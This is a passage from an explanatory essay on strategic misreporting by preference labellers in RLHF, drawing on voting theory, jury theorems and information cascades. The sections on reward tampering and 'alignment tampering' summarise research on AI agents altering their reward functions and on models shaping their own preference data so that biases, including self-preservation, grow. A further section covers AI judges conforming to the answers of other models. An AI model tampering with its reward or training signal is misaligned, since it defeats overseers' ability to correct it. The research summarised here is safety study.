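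Reweighting changes how much each label counts without changing the label itself. Suppose the 27 labellers who always pick B belong to a group that makes up half of the chatbot's users. The developer can count each of their labels 2.7 times, which evens out the split and reduces the fitted score gap from 1 to 0. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the labels are for. Coyne thinks weighting by group may make sense when labellers provide evidence or exercise authority, but probably not when their job is to extend the developer's own judgement.

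The developer could also reach zero by collecting more data. With 730 existing labels for A and 270 for B, it could recruit people who are likely to pick B until it has another 460 labels for B. Each recruit might be sincere, but the developer is doing what the labeller did when she gave a 10 to offset two 4s. It has a fixed target and chooses the new data by looking at the old.

Since the arithmetic is the same, any objection that applies to the labeller but not to the developer must rest on something else. It may rest partly on whose aim the response serves. A developer that compensates for an under-represented group is pursuing the purpose for which it collected the data. The labeller is acting on her own idea of how chatbots should behave, which may be better but which nobody else has agreed to.

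Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Adapted to labels, the test would be whether the response would still work if the developer knew the reason for it. The labeller's 10 would fail. Anyone who wanted a mean of 6 or more would have given a 10 against two 4s, so a developer who knew her method could infer that her real score was at least 6. If it then replaced the 10 with a 6, the mean would fall back to 4.67. By contrast, the developer's own balancing still works when the developer knows about it, though it could mislead a company that bought the dataset and took the even split for public opinion.

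It also matters whether the designer's rule invites labellers to respond to one another's labels. A project that shows a running tally and asks its labellers to reach agreement has little reason to object when they do. The wording of the question matters too. A developer that shows the tally and asks what the system should be able to produce has more or less asked people to vote, and voters often take polls into account. There is no such invitation when the developer asks which reply is more helpful and keeps the labels secret.

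### Corruption or participation

Whether strategic labelling is wrong, rather than merely inconvenient, is a separate matter. The case that it corrupts the reward signal goes roughly like this:

1. The developer asks a question, and a labeller who takes on the task agrees to answer it.
2. The Bradley–Terry fit treats every label as a noisy answer to that question, because nothing in the formula represents what a labeller hopes to achieve.
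3. A label that somebody picks to counter other labels isn't an answer to the question, so it pulls the fitted score away from what the developer set out to measure.
4. Training spreads the error to other prompts and can enlarge it, at the expense of users who had no say.
5. The strategic labeller gets more influence than the labellers who answered honestly, which is unfair to them.

The claim about the Bradley–Terry fit is true, and the one about training follows from how reward models generalise. The claim about the fitted score drifting is weaker than it looks, because if the labeller who thinks the reply deserves a 6 is right and her colleagues are wrong, her 10 brings the mean closer to the truth. But the developer can't count on the strategic labeller being right, and it hired several people so as not to depend on any one of them. A labeller on a panel with authority over the system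 keeps her agreement to answer by pushing for the behaviour she wants.

The opposing case treats labelling as politics:

1. Preference labels help to decide how a system treats the people who use it, so labelling is a collective decision even if nobody describes it that way.
2. People who take part in a collective decision may use their input to get the best result available, given what the others want.
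3. They don't lie by doing so, because a vote isn't a statement of fact.
4. When people can gain by responding to one another, they have a reason to find out what others think and how the rule works, and the decision is better for it.

Most of the argument for this side comes from Dowding and van Hees, who are writing about elections. Their main example is the supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election to keep George W. Bush out. They call this sincere manipulation because these voters wanted the candidate they voted for to win, as the best result within reach. The voters were no more lying about their preferences than someone who buys beer because she can't afford champagne.

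Dowding and van Hees contrast this with a case in which a voter asks for something she doesn't want. A committee keeps the status quo, X, unless another option gets more first-place votes than any rival. Two members rank Z first, one ranks Y first, and one ranks X first and Z last. If everyone votes honestly, Z wins. If the member who prefers X pretends to like Y best, Y and Z tie with two first-place votes each, and X stays in place. She gets her favourite by voting for something else, which Dowding and van Hees count as insincere.

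The averaging labeller fails this test because she asks for a 10 to get a 6, which she wouldn't get by asking for a 6. The labeller in the job question is harder to classify. She resembles the Gore voters in that she marks B to get B. But the developer asked her which reply was more helpful, and voters are not asked a question like that. Although she is sincere in trying to get what she marked, she is insincere in giving an answer she believes is false. The comparison with voting therefore helps her case only if her label was a vote.

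Dowding and van Hees also prove which voting rules are safe from insincere manipulation, meaning that any group that can gain by manipulating can do so sincerely. The condition is that the winner still wins when some voters change their rankings to put it first, however they rank the other options. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, meets this condition, but taking the mean of the scores does not. If three labellers give scores of 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4.67, but if the third then changes her score to 4.67, the mean falls to 4.22.

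The Borda count also fails. Suppose it gives three options 2, 1 and 0 points, and the winner leads a rival by one point. If two voters who already rank the winner first move the rival from third place to second, the rival gains two points and overtakes the winner. When critics pointed out that people could manipulate his rule, Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." Under idealised conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs as the Borda count does, so a defence of manipulation that works best for plurality voting doesn't carry over to reward models.

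Even sincere manipulation may do damage by making decisions harder to understand. Dowding and van Hees answer five such objections from the 1973 doctoral thesis of Mark Satterthwaite, an economist who, like Gibbard, proved a basic theorem about manipulation.

Satterthwaite worried that people who understand the voting rule gain an advantage over those who don't. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is ignorance, and that a democracy should want its voters to know how the rule works and what their neighbours think. Satterthwaite also thought it wasteful for voters to investigate each other's preferences, but they regard this as a good part of what politics is for. He argued that strategic voters have a reason to hide their views, and they answer that people can do this under any rule. In a two-candidate race, where nobody gains by voting against the candidate they prefer, supporters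 of the underdog can still pretend that the front-runner has already won, hoping that the other side stays at home. He complained that strategic votes blur a politician's record, and they say that constituents mainly need to know how the politician voted. The last objection is that results may come to depend on people's bad guesses about each other. They concede that this is perhaps the strongest objection, but think it gives people even more reason to inform themselves.

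Most of these replies assume that voters can communicate. Voters can read polls, argue and form alliances, whereas labellers usually work on separate screens and aren't told the tally or the fitting method. A labeller therefore can't get the missing information by taking more interest, as a voter can by following politics. These working conditions create the inequality that Dowding and van Hees attribute to missing information. They also make guessing harder than in an election, since the labeller who expected two 4s and met two 9s had no poll to check beforehand.

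Other writers on elections disagree about how strong the case against strategic voting is. MacIntyre (2002), in *|n| cheers for democracy*, goes further than Dowding and van Hees, arguing that democracy demands strategy and that misrepresentation need never harm a majority. The averaging example shows why the second claim can't simply be extended to scores. When two labellers want a 9 and the third wants a 6, honest reports give a mean of 8. If the third gives 0 and the other two retaliate with 10s, the mean is 6.67, which leaves both members of the majority worse off than under honest reporting. By contrast, *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections* largely accepts Satterthwaite's objections, but allows that some of the effects he deplored encourage cooperation.

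Another argument for strategic labelling may suit preference labels better than elections. A label records which output somebody prefers but not how strongly. Laiho's master's thesis, *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (2026), describes the philosopher Aki Lehtinen's claim that voters can express this strength of feeling by voting strategically, even when the ballot asks only for a ranking. Dowding and van Hees cite simulations by Lehtinen in which strategic voting under some well-known rules gave higher average utility than honest voting. Strategic labels might likewise restore some of the information that the format leaves out, but only if the people who care most about the job question are also the ones who take the trouble to misreport. A labeller can also misreport because she understands the software better or has more time.

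Laiho concludes that the ethical status of strategic voting is contestable, and that anybody who recommends a voting rule because it is hard to manipulate should first say what is wrong with manipulation. The answer can be more definite for labelling. If the developer asks for a judgement, a labeller who gives a false one to move the result has corrupted the data, even if she means well. If the developer asks people to decide, tells them how it will count their labels and lets them see how others are voting, they do nothing wrong by responding to each other. Few labelling projects come close to meeting those conditions, so most strategic labelling that people could do today would count as corruption, though a developer that leaves its question vague deserves some of the blame.

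### Reward tampering

Like labellers, the system in training can interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of interference. It excludes cases where the system merely exploits a badly designed reward, which it calls gaming. A chatbot that writes long answers because the reward model overrates length is gaming the reward. It would be tampering if it altered the reward model's code or influenced the feedback used to train that model.

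In their main example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the error. Two other squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will switch on the reward for both and collect everything.

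Everitt and colleagues explain what is wrong with this by referring to the conditions the designer was relying on. Here, the designer assumed that the agent wouldn't walk around the user or step on the reward squares. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making one of those conditions fail. Everitt and colleagues stress that nobody can identify tampering from the states, actions and rewards alone. Somebody also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions should hold. Similarly, in Gibbard's game forms, somebody has to specify which action is the honest one.

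Sincere labels are one of the conditions of an ordinary labelling project. A strategic misreport breaks that condition and may change the reward function, so it affects the reward model much as tampering does. But the agent in the grid tampers to collect more reward, while a labeller receives none of the reward and wants the finished system to behave in a certain way. The labeller is also part of the reward process, not the system in training. In a self-rewarding loop, the model is both the labeller and the system in training, so a bias in its labels could count as both a misreport and tampering.

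One of the paper's remedies uses the same device as the clerical-error test. The agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, regardless of how its actions changed the real one. It then has no reason to influence the real reward function, except to learn more about the hypothetical one. The closest equivalent in labelling is to collect a first round before anybody has seen a tally, and to train on that round whatever happens later. This would stop labellers from reacting to labels they have seen, but it wouldn't stop the labeller in the job question, who only guessed at the other labels.

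Another remedy treats feedback as evidence about what the designer wants, and ignores sources that the agent has reason to distrust. For labels, this would mean reading the 10 as "at least 6". Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify in advance how feedback arises from people's real wishes, and that the usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally to get the task done, doesn't describe feedback that somebody has corrupted.

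### When a model shapes its own preference data

A model can also change the reward signal without altering the reward function, even if every label is true. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) use the title term for cases where a model in training influences its own preference dataset so that RLHF strengthens unwanted behaviour. This is possible because developers usually ask labellers to compare the model's own outputs, and because a label records which output is better but not why.

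They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer prompts containing "can you" with good replies that mentioned "AI" about half the time and poor replies that didn't the other half. They generated four replies to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst replies to each prompt formed a preference pair. In 41% of pairs, the chosen reply mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

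When two replies had similar content, the labeller, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its labels preferred the one with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. Further training with reinforcement learning or DPO raised the share of replies that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The team also trained models that linked better writing to sexism, to promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, and to self-preservation. For these they used a lighter method, generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, and every bias they tried became more common.

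None of this is manipulation in the social-choice sense. The labellers answered sincerely, and their answers wouldn't have changed if someone had altered the rest of the pool. Only the set of replies in front of them changed, as when a committee chair decides which motions go to a vote. The model also didn't need to know that it was in training. The researchers built the link between quality and bias themselves, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They found that the bias grew because of this link. It didn't grow when biased and unbiased replies were about equally good, but a slight difference in quality tripled it, from 11% to 33% of replies.

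The name fits some of the results better than others. Hahm and colleagues also had independent reward models pick the best of several replies, after checking that these reward models preferred replies without "AI" when the content was similar. The bias still grew. But the biased model's outputs were not used to train those reward models, so by the paper's definition no preference dataset had been tampered with. Anyone who chooses the better reply will also choose the biased one if the better reply is always biased. The clearest evidence for influence through the data comes from models that had no link between mentioning AI and giving better replies. After training against a reward model built on the biased dataset, one of these models increased its mentions of AI from 10% to 21% of replies, and another from 11% to 15%.

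Suppose a labeller in this experiment notices that the helpful replies keep praising Coca-Cola. She has to say which reply is more helpful. If she marks those replies down to stop the advertising from spreading, she answers the developer's question falsely and is misreporting strategically. If she answers honestly, she helps to train a chatbot that advertises. Coyne's main recommendation, to split the task into separate dimensions and ask about each one, would spare her this choice. She could say that the reply is helpful and that it is an advertisement, and the developer could decide what to do about the advertising.

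## Labellers who judge a shared question

Some labelling questions are factual, such as whether a reply advertises Coca-Cola, whether a drug dosage is right or, if the guidelines define harm tightly enough, whether a reply is harmful. People who disagree about how chatbots should behave can still all want a dataset that answers these questions correctly. They should usually report what they see, but under some aggregation rules a labeller who cares only about accuracy does better by reporting the opposite.

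The usual reason for asking several people is the Condorcet jury theorem. If labellers make independent mistakes and each is right more than half the time, their majority is right more often than any one of them. Three labellers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. But Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that most proofs of the theorem assume people vote sincerely. In their model, all the voters want the better option to win, yet sincere voting by everyone isn't a Nash equilibrium, so a voter could get a better result by changing only her own vote.

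### Voting as if decisive

A label changes the recorded verdict only when the other labels leave it open. A labeller who cares about the verdict should therefore choose as though her label were decisive. If it is decisive, she can infer something about what the others saw.

Take a project that records an output as harmful only if all three labellers say so. Half the outputs are harmful, and each labeller independently gets the right impression 70% of the time. One of them reads an output that seems harmless to her. Going by her own reading, the chance of harm is 30%. But if either of the others has said "harmless", the project will record "harmless" whatever she does. Her label matters only if both of them said "harmful", and in that case, assuming they were honest, the chance of harm is

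$$\frac{0.7\times0.7\times0.3}{0.7\times0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.3\times0.7}=\frac{0.147}{0.210}=70\%$$

Two readings of "harmful" outweigh her one reading of "harmless", so she should label the output harmful. She can work this out without seeing the other labels.

The opposite rule, which records an output as harmful if even one labeller says so, is more worrying. A cautious developer might choose it to hear from any labeller who sees harm. But her report changes the result only when the other two saw none, and in that case the chance of harm is 30%. Unless she thinks that missing a harmful output is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, she has a reason not to report what she saw.

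With a simple majority the problem disappears, at least in this example. Her label matters only if the other two disagree, in which case their readings cancel out and she has only her own to go on. The general reason is that when labellers share an aim, anything one of them gains by misreporting, they all gain. So if the rule already makes the best possible use of honest labels, no labeller can gain by misreporting.

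Majority rule doesn't always make the best use of them, though. Suppose three labellers check long calculations, half of which contain a mistake. Each labeller has a 40% chance of finding a mistake if there is one, and a 5% chance of thinking she has found one if there isn't. Finding a mistake is therefore much stronger evidence than finding nothing. A labeller who finds nothing puts the chance of a mistake at 39%. But under majority rule her report is decisive only when exactly one of the others has reported a mistake, and in that case the chance is 76%, so she should report a mistake that she hasn't seen. The developer can fix this by treating a single report as enough to conclude that there is a mistake, which makes it best for each labeller to report honestly.

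All of this applies where a project reduces several labels to one verdict before training, as many prominent systems do. If a project instead fits a Bradley–Terry model to the separate labels, no single label is decisive, because every label moves the scores a little.

### When second-guessing helps the group

The record improves if one labeller reasons this way and the other two are honest, but all three can ruin the record if they all reason this way. The table shows the error rates in the harm example.

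| How the three labellers behave | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs recorded as harmful | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 65.7% | 2.7% | 34.2% |
| One always says "harmful", two are honest | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| Each overrides 31% of her "harmless" readings | 49.9% | 14.1% | 32% |
| All always say "harmful" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All honest, and two votes are enough | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

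Game theory predicts the 31% rate if all three labellers reason alike and can't agree on who should override their reading. The more often the others override theirs, the weaker the evidence from their "harmful" labels, and at 31% a labeller who reads "harmless" no longer gains by switching to "harmful". The average error is slightly lower than under honest labelling, but harmless outputs are classified as harmful five times as often, so whether the labellers have helped depends on how much the developer minds that mistake. Changing the rule helps far more than any amount of second-guessing by the labellers.

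*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that when a jury must be unanimous to convict, strategic voting can make both kinds of error likely, and a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often. Adding labellers has a similar effect in the harm example. With six labellers instead of three, each reports "harmful" for 65% of the outputs she reads as harmless, and the share of harmless outputs recorded as harmful rises from 14.1% to 18.6%. Six honest labellers would make that error on fewer than one in a thousand harmless outputs, but they would also miss 88% of the harmful ones. If the project instead required four votes out of six, honest labelling would be an equilibrium, with 7% of harmless outputs recorded as harmful and 26% of harmful ones missed.

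Some rules that look like unanimity don't create the problem. Suppose a project keeps a comparison only when all three labellers agree, and discards the rest. A labeller who thinks B is right but marks A is more likely to hurt the dataset than help it. If each labeller is 70% accurate, there is a 21% chance that the other two both chose A, and her false label then keeps a comparison that is 70% likely to be right. There is a 37% chance that they both chose B, and her false label then discards a comparison that was 93% likely to be right. Real juries that can't agree also have a third outcome, a mistrial, and *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model.

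*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether people reason like this. It put laboratory subjects into groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction, and let some groups deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well than the individual votes did. The subjects knew the voting rule and the size of their group, which contractors on labelling platforms often don't, so the experiment is better evidence that people can reason this way than that labellers do.

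### Cascades and visible ratings

A labeller who can see earlier labels doesn't have to imagine being decisive. If the first two labels say "harmful" and her own reading is "harmless", she has the same evidence as in the calculation above, and the chance of harm is again 70%, so she says "harmful". The fourth labeller can work out that the third would have said "harmful" whatever she saw. The third label therefore tells him nothing, and he is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people stop acting on what they know themselves and later choices carry no new information.

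A cascade can settle on the wrong answer. If each labeller follows her own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced, the first two labels are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two. The wrong answer therefore wins in $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or about 16%, of cases, even if the project collects a thousand labels. With 101 independent labellers of the same ability, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. The cascade is hard to spot because a long run of identical labels looks like overwhelming evidence.

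A cascade can happen without anyone being dishonest. If the developer asked whether the output is harmful, all things considered, the third labeller answered sincerely, and she isn't manipulating by the counterfactual criterion because she treats the other labels as evidence. But if the developer asked how the output struck her, she misreported. Developers who collect many labels to average out mistakes need to know how the output struck each labeller.

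People also follow each other for reasons that have little to do with careful inference. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. Randomisation was needed because good comments attract up-votes anyway, so up-votes alone don't show that voters influenced each other. Compared with untreated comments, those given an artificial up-vote were 32% more likely to be voted up by the next person who saw them, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average.

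Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them that the two effects cancelled out. According to MIT News, positive herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

The votes could have changed because different people voted or because the same kinds of people voted differently. Taylor (2013) explains in a blog post about the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the team could separate these explanations because it observed the same users repeatedly and could see when they abstained. The manipulation drew more voters, but the team found little sign that it drew a different type of person, while the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the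 effect.

An up-vote on a comment mixes approval with judgement, so these percentages don't apply to questions such as whether a dosage is correct. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who worked on earlier experiments of this kind, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might reflect a general habit of up-voting on that site. Still, a single arbitrary vote was enough to attract more votes. In a labelling project that displays a running tally, a strategic labeller who goes first could gain more from the people who follow her than from her own label.

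### Paying labellers to agree

A developer can make labellers care about matching each other's answers even when they can't see them. Standard measures of labeller agreement, such as Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, discount matches expected by chance. Coyne thinks checking agreement suits labels that extend the designers' judgement or record a judgement of fact, but not labels that represent a population's preferences or carry authority of their own.

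Labellers may misreport even on questions of fact when their pay or further work depends on agreement. Suppose the labellers in the earlier example, who check calculations, each get a bonus for matching one other labeller chosen at random. A labeller who finds a mistake is 89% sure that the calculation is wrong. But most labellers miss mistakes, so there is only a 36% chance that the other labeller reported one. She is therefore more likely to earn the bonus if she hides the mistake and writes "no mistake". This is the opposite of the incentive when a majority vote decides the record, where labellers who care about accuracy have a reason to report mistakes even when they find none.

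The labellers can earn even more by not checking. If everyone always writes "no mistake", they match every time, rather than 71% of the time when they answer honestly. They don't need to arrange this, because anyone who expects the others to give the obvious answer has a reason to give it too. A chance-corrected measure such as κ would give no credit for these answers, but a per-match bonus pays for every one that matches.

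Dropping labellers who often disagree with their peers has the same effect as the bonus, and it also removes the people who notice what others miss. Scoring labellers against gold labels, answers the developer settled in advance, avoids this problem because other labellers' guesses don't change the gold answer. But it rewards labellers for guessing what the developer thinks, which is a fault only if the developer is wrong or wanted an independent opinion. Peer-prediction payments still compare labellers with each other but try to remove the reward for a safe guess.

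### AI labellers and the labels they see

A developer can easily show an AI labeller other labels without meaning to influence it. A prompt may include worked examples with verdicts, or other models' answers for the labeller to review. Recent experiments show that an AI labeller can shift its own judgements towards those it is shown.

The simplest test adds a claim about popular opinion to the prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) ended the prompt with a statement that 90% of people believe one of the two answers is better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used a similar bandwagon cue in favour of the worse response. Across seven language models acting as judges, the cue changed between 1 and 15 verdicts per 100 beyond those expected to change by chance, and between 3 and 6 for five of the models. This is the closest of the recent experiments to ordinary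 preference labelling, and its effects are mostly modest.

Worked examples can have a larger effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many examples in the judge's prompt had a "yes" verdict. With mostly "yes" examples, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another, but the judge agreed with people no more often. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. The judge accepted or rejected single answers, and the effect is untested for models that compare two. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual items.

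The largest shifts come from experiments in which a model answers a factual question and then learns that other models disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models and found that peers who all gave the same wrong answer made a model give up its correct one on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions where it had to recall a fact unaided. The model usually switched to the peers' answer.

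Some of this may be instability rather than conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared models that saw their peers' answers with models that only reconsidered their own. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, 37% of answers changed on reconsideration alone. Of the 3,277 answers that did not, 960 (29%) switched to a peer's answer when the model saw its peers' choices. Those 960 are about 18% of all the answers, while 47% of all answers changed after models saw their peers' choices, so the raw rate of change substantially overstates conformity.

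The evidence suggests that when models change their answers because several others disagree, they are doing something cruder than the third labeller's reasoning in the cascade. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), six copies of the same assertion changed the model's answer 74.7% of the time, more often than six distinct speakers did (62.7%). Repetition adds no evidence, so a model that weighed evidence properly would be swayed less by the copies. The models' initial confidence also barely predicted which answers they would abandon.

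Larger models seem less likely to conform to a wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, models of at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models of up to 4 billion. Each added dissenter made the large models conform less, while the small ones mostly kept conforming until the peers giving the wrong answer had nearly lost their majority. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found a similar pattern in debates between models, which were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model had started with it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared labels attributed to friends, human experts and other models, and found that models gave more weight to the experts than to other models.

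A model that gives in to a majority may still have some internal trace of its first view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for the original premise in the internal representations of four models after they gave in, which happened between 8% (Qwen3.5-4B) and 90% (Llama) of the time. The premise was often still detectable, though far more weakly in Llama. In two of the models, merely mentioning an alternative weakened the trace about as much as giving in did, so the trace is not a clean measure of what a model believes. But if the finding holds up, a label in the dataset can hide a disagreement that could still have been detected in the model.

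Reducing conformity is only a partial remedy. The study of 23 models also measured how often a model with a wrong answer accepts a correct one from its peers, and concluded that methods for reducing conformity trade this ability off against the ability to resist peers' wrong answers. A developer that wants independent labels can avoid the trade-off by not showing the models each other's answers.

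### Independent labels first, discussion afterwards

When labellers answer separately, the developer can see how they split and choose the aggregation rule afterwards. If labellers know that the developer will do this competently, they also have less reason to adjust their labels to correct for a bad rule. If they instead discuss the question and give a single answer, nobody can later recover how many of them would have reached it alone.

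But labels don't include the labellers' reasons. In the calculation example, at least one of three labellers finds a mistake 78% of the time, but an honest majority vote catches only 35% of mistakes, because usually only one labeller finds the mistake. If she can point to the faulty line, the others can check it, and the group could catch nearly all of the 78%. Discussion helps even when nobody has evidence to show the others. With the unanimity rule for harm unchanged, three honest labellers could share their readings and then all vote with the majority, which would cut the average error from 34.2% to 21.6%.

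This depends on the labellers wanting the same result. A labeller who wants the output marked harmful regardless can lie in the discussion as easily as on the label. The voting rule also affects whether the discussion is useful, and Feddersen told Chen (2002) that requiring unanimity appears to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

Developers can get much of both benefits by collecting independent labels before showing anyone another answer. The main drawback is the extra time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, then labelled without seeing the model's labels. Labelling without them took about 50% longer and lowered agreement slightly, so the researchers went back to showing them. The small drop in agreement doesn't show whether that decision was wise, because pre-filled labels could raise agreement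 simply by pulling both annotators towards the same answer.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, showed annotators the model's answers only after they had made their own judgements. When an expert reviewed the cases where people and model disagreed, the original human labels were precise but often caught only about half of what they should have. That figure comes from the disputed cases, so it exaggerates how much the annotators missed overall. But some of the omissions were plain once the model had pointed them out. For example, one writer complained in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and nobody had marked the writer as a vegetarian.

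## What the manipulability theorems say about learned rewards

People who share an aim will usually report honestly if the developer picks a good enough rule. It is harder to get honest reports from people who want different things from a chatbot, and a group of theorems, mostly from the 1970s, establishes limits on how well any rule can do so.

Suppose the job question has a third possible reply, C, which advises the user to stay put. Each labeller ranks the three replies, and an aggregation rule $f$ picks the one that the chatbot will give. Let $P_i$ be labeller $i$'s true ranking, $P_i'$ any other ranking she could submit, and $P_{-i}$ the rankings that everyone else submits. The rule is strategyproof if

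$$f(P_i,P_{-i})\succeq_i f(P_i',P_{-i})\qquad\text{for all } i,\,P_i,\,P_i',\,P_{-i}$$

where $\succeq_i$ means that labeller $i$, going by her true ranking, likes the first result at least as much as the second. Honesty has to be her best choice against every combination of other reports, including combinations that nobody would ever submit. A single exception makes the rule manipulable.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

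In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting rule could meet this standard. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved it independently in the following decade. Their theorem applies to any rule that meets four conditions:

- Participants submit rankings, and they may submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks exactly one outcome.
- Chance plays no part.
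- At least three outcomes can win, each under some set of ballots.

Such a rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets her favourite among the outcomes that can win. The theorem requires at least three outcomes that can win, so it does not apply to a rule that lists a hundred replies but only ever picks A or B.

The original proofs used Arrow's impossibility theorem, an earlier result about combining rankings. A later proof by Barberà and Peleg is easier to follow. Suppose two labellers, Ana and Ben, vote under a strategyproof rule that allows at least three replies to win. Once Ana's ballot is fixed, Ben's menu is the set of replies he can make win with his own ballot.

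1. Ben always gets the reply he likes best on his menu. Otherwise he would gain by submitting whichever ballot leads to it.
2. Ana's favourite is always on the menu. Some pair of ballots makes it win. If Ben submits his half of that pair, Ana can get her favourite by submitting hers, so her honest ballot must do equally well.
3. The menu depends only on Ana's favourite. Suppose two of her possible ballots both put A first, but C is on Ben's menu under only one of them. If Ben ranks C first and A second, he gets C in that case and A in the other. Ana would then switch to the ballot that keeps C off the menu.
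4. The menu contains either Ana's favourite alone or every reply that can win. Suppose her favourite is A, and the menu has B on it but not C. Let Ana rank the replies A, C, B, while Ben ranks them C, B, A. Honest ballots produce B, the best that Ben can get. If Ana pretends that C is her favourite, C joins the menu and Ben takes it. She prefers C to B, so she has gained by lying.
5. The menu is of the same kind whatever Ana's favourite is. Suppose it contained only A when she ranks A first, but everything when she ranks B first. Let her rank the replies B, A, C, and let Ben put C first. Honesty gives her C, whereas pretending to like A best gives her A.

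Ana is the dictator if the menu only ever contains her favourite reply, and Ben is the dictator if it always contains every reply. Induction extends the argument to larger groups. The last two steps require a third reply, which is why a majority vote between two replies can be strategyproof without a dictator.

### Scores, lotteries and shortlists

Asking for something other than a ranking does not rule out strategic reporting. Gibbard's 1973 paper proves a more general result about game forms, which are procedures where participants' actions determine the outcome. Those actions could be giving marks out of ten, a thumbs-down or 5,000 pairwise labels. If three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, at least one participant could have preferences for which no action is best whatever the others do.

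If a labeller's most useful label depends on what the others submit, no wording of the question can identify it in advance. A developer therefore cannot word the question so that the labeller's sincere answer is always her most useful one, although the definition of a sincere label seems to allow this.

Slightly more rules can be strategyproof if they are allowed to use chance. Defining strategyproofness for such rules requires knowing how people compare lotteries, which a ranking doesn't settle. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of a voter who values three options at 3, 2 and 0. She would rather have the middle one for certain than a coin flip between the best and the worst. If the values were 3, 1 and 0, her ranking would be the same, but she would take the coin flip. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, therefore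 requires that honesty maximise a voter's expected utility under every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

Some rules pass this test. One is random dictatorship, which means drawing one ballot at random and following it. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of what he called unilateral rules, in which only one voter affects the outcome, and duple rules, in which only a fixed pair of options can win.

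If there are at least three options and the rule must also never pick one that everyone ranks below another, the only possible rules are mixtures of dictatorships. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the only possible rule is a fixed dictatorship. A mixture can fail this stricter condition. Suppose Ana values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while Ben values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. Drawing one of their ballots with equal probability gives each of them an expected value of 0.5, while choosing C would give each of them 0.9.

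Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers ballots without ties. If voters can express indifference, a second voter can break the dictator's ties. This serial dictatorship is strategyproof but is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard thought the exception hardly mattered, because any strategyproof rule still behaves like one of his mixtures when nobody is indifferent. Gibbard in 1978 and Hylland in 1980 extended the results for rules that use chance beyond ranked ballots. Gibbard regarded the rules that remain strategyproof as "grossly defective". Conitzer and Walsh view some of them more favourably, including random dictatorship.

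A rule can also return several winners and leave the final choice open, as a developer might by drawing up a shortlist of acceptable replies. Duggan and Schwartz covered this case in a theorem published in 2000. With three or more options, at least one of the following holds:

- The rule treats some voters differently from others.
- Some option can never win.
- Every voter's favourite is always among the winners.
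- An optimist or a pessimist can manipulate the rule.

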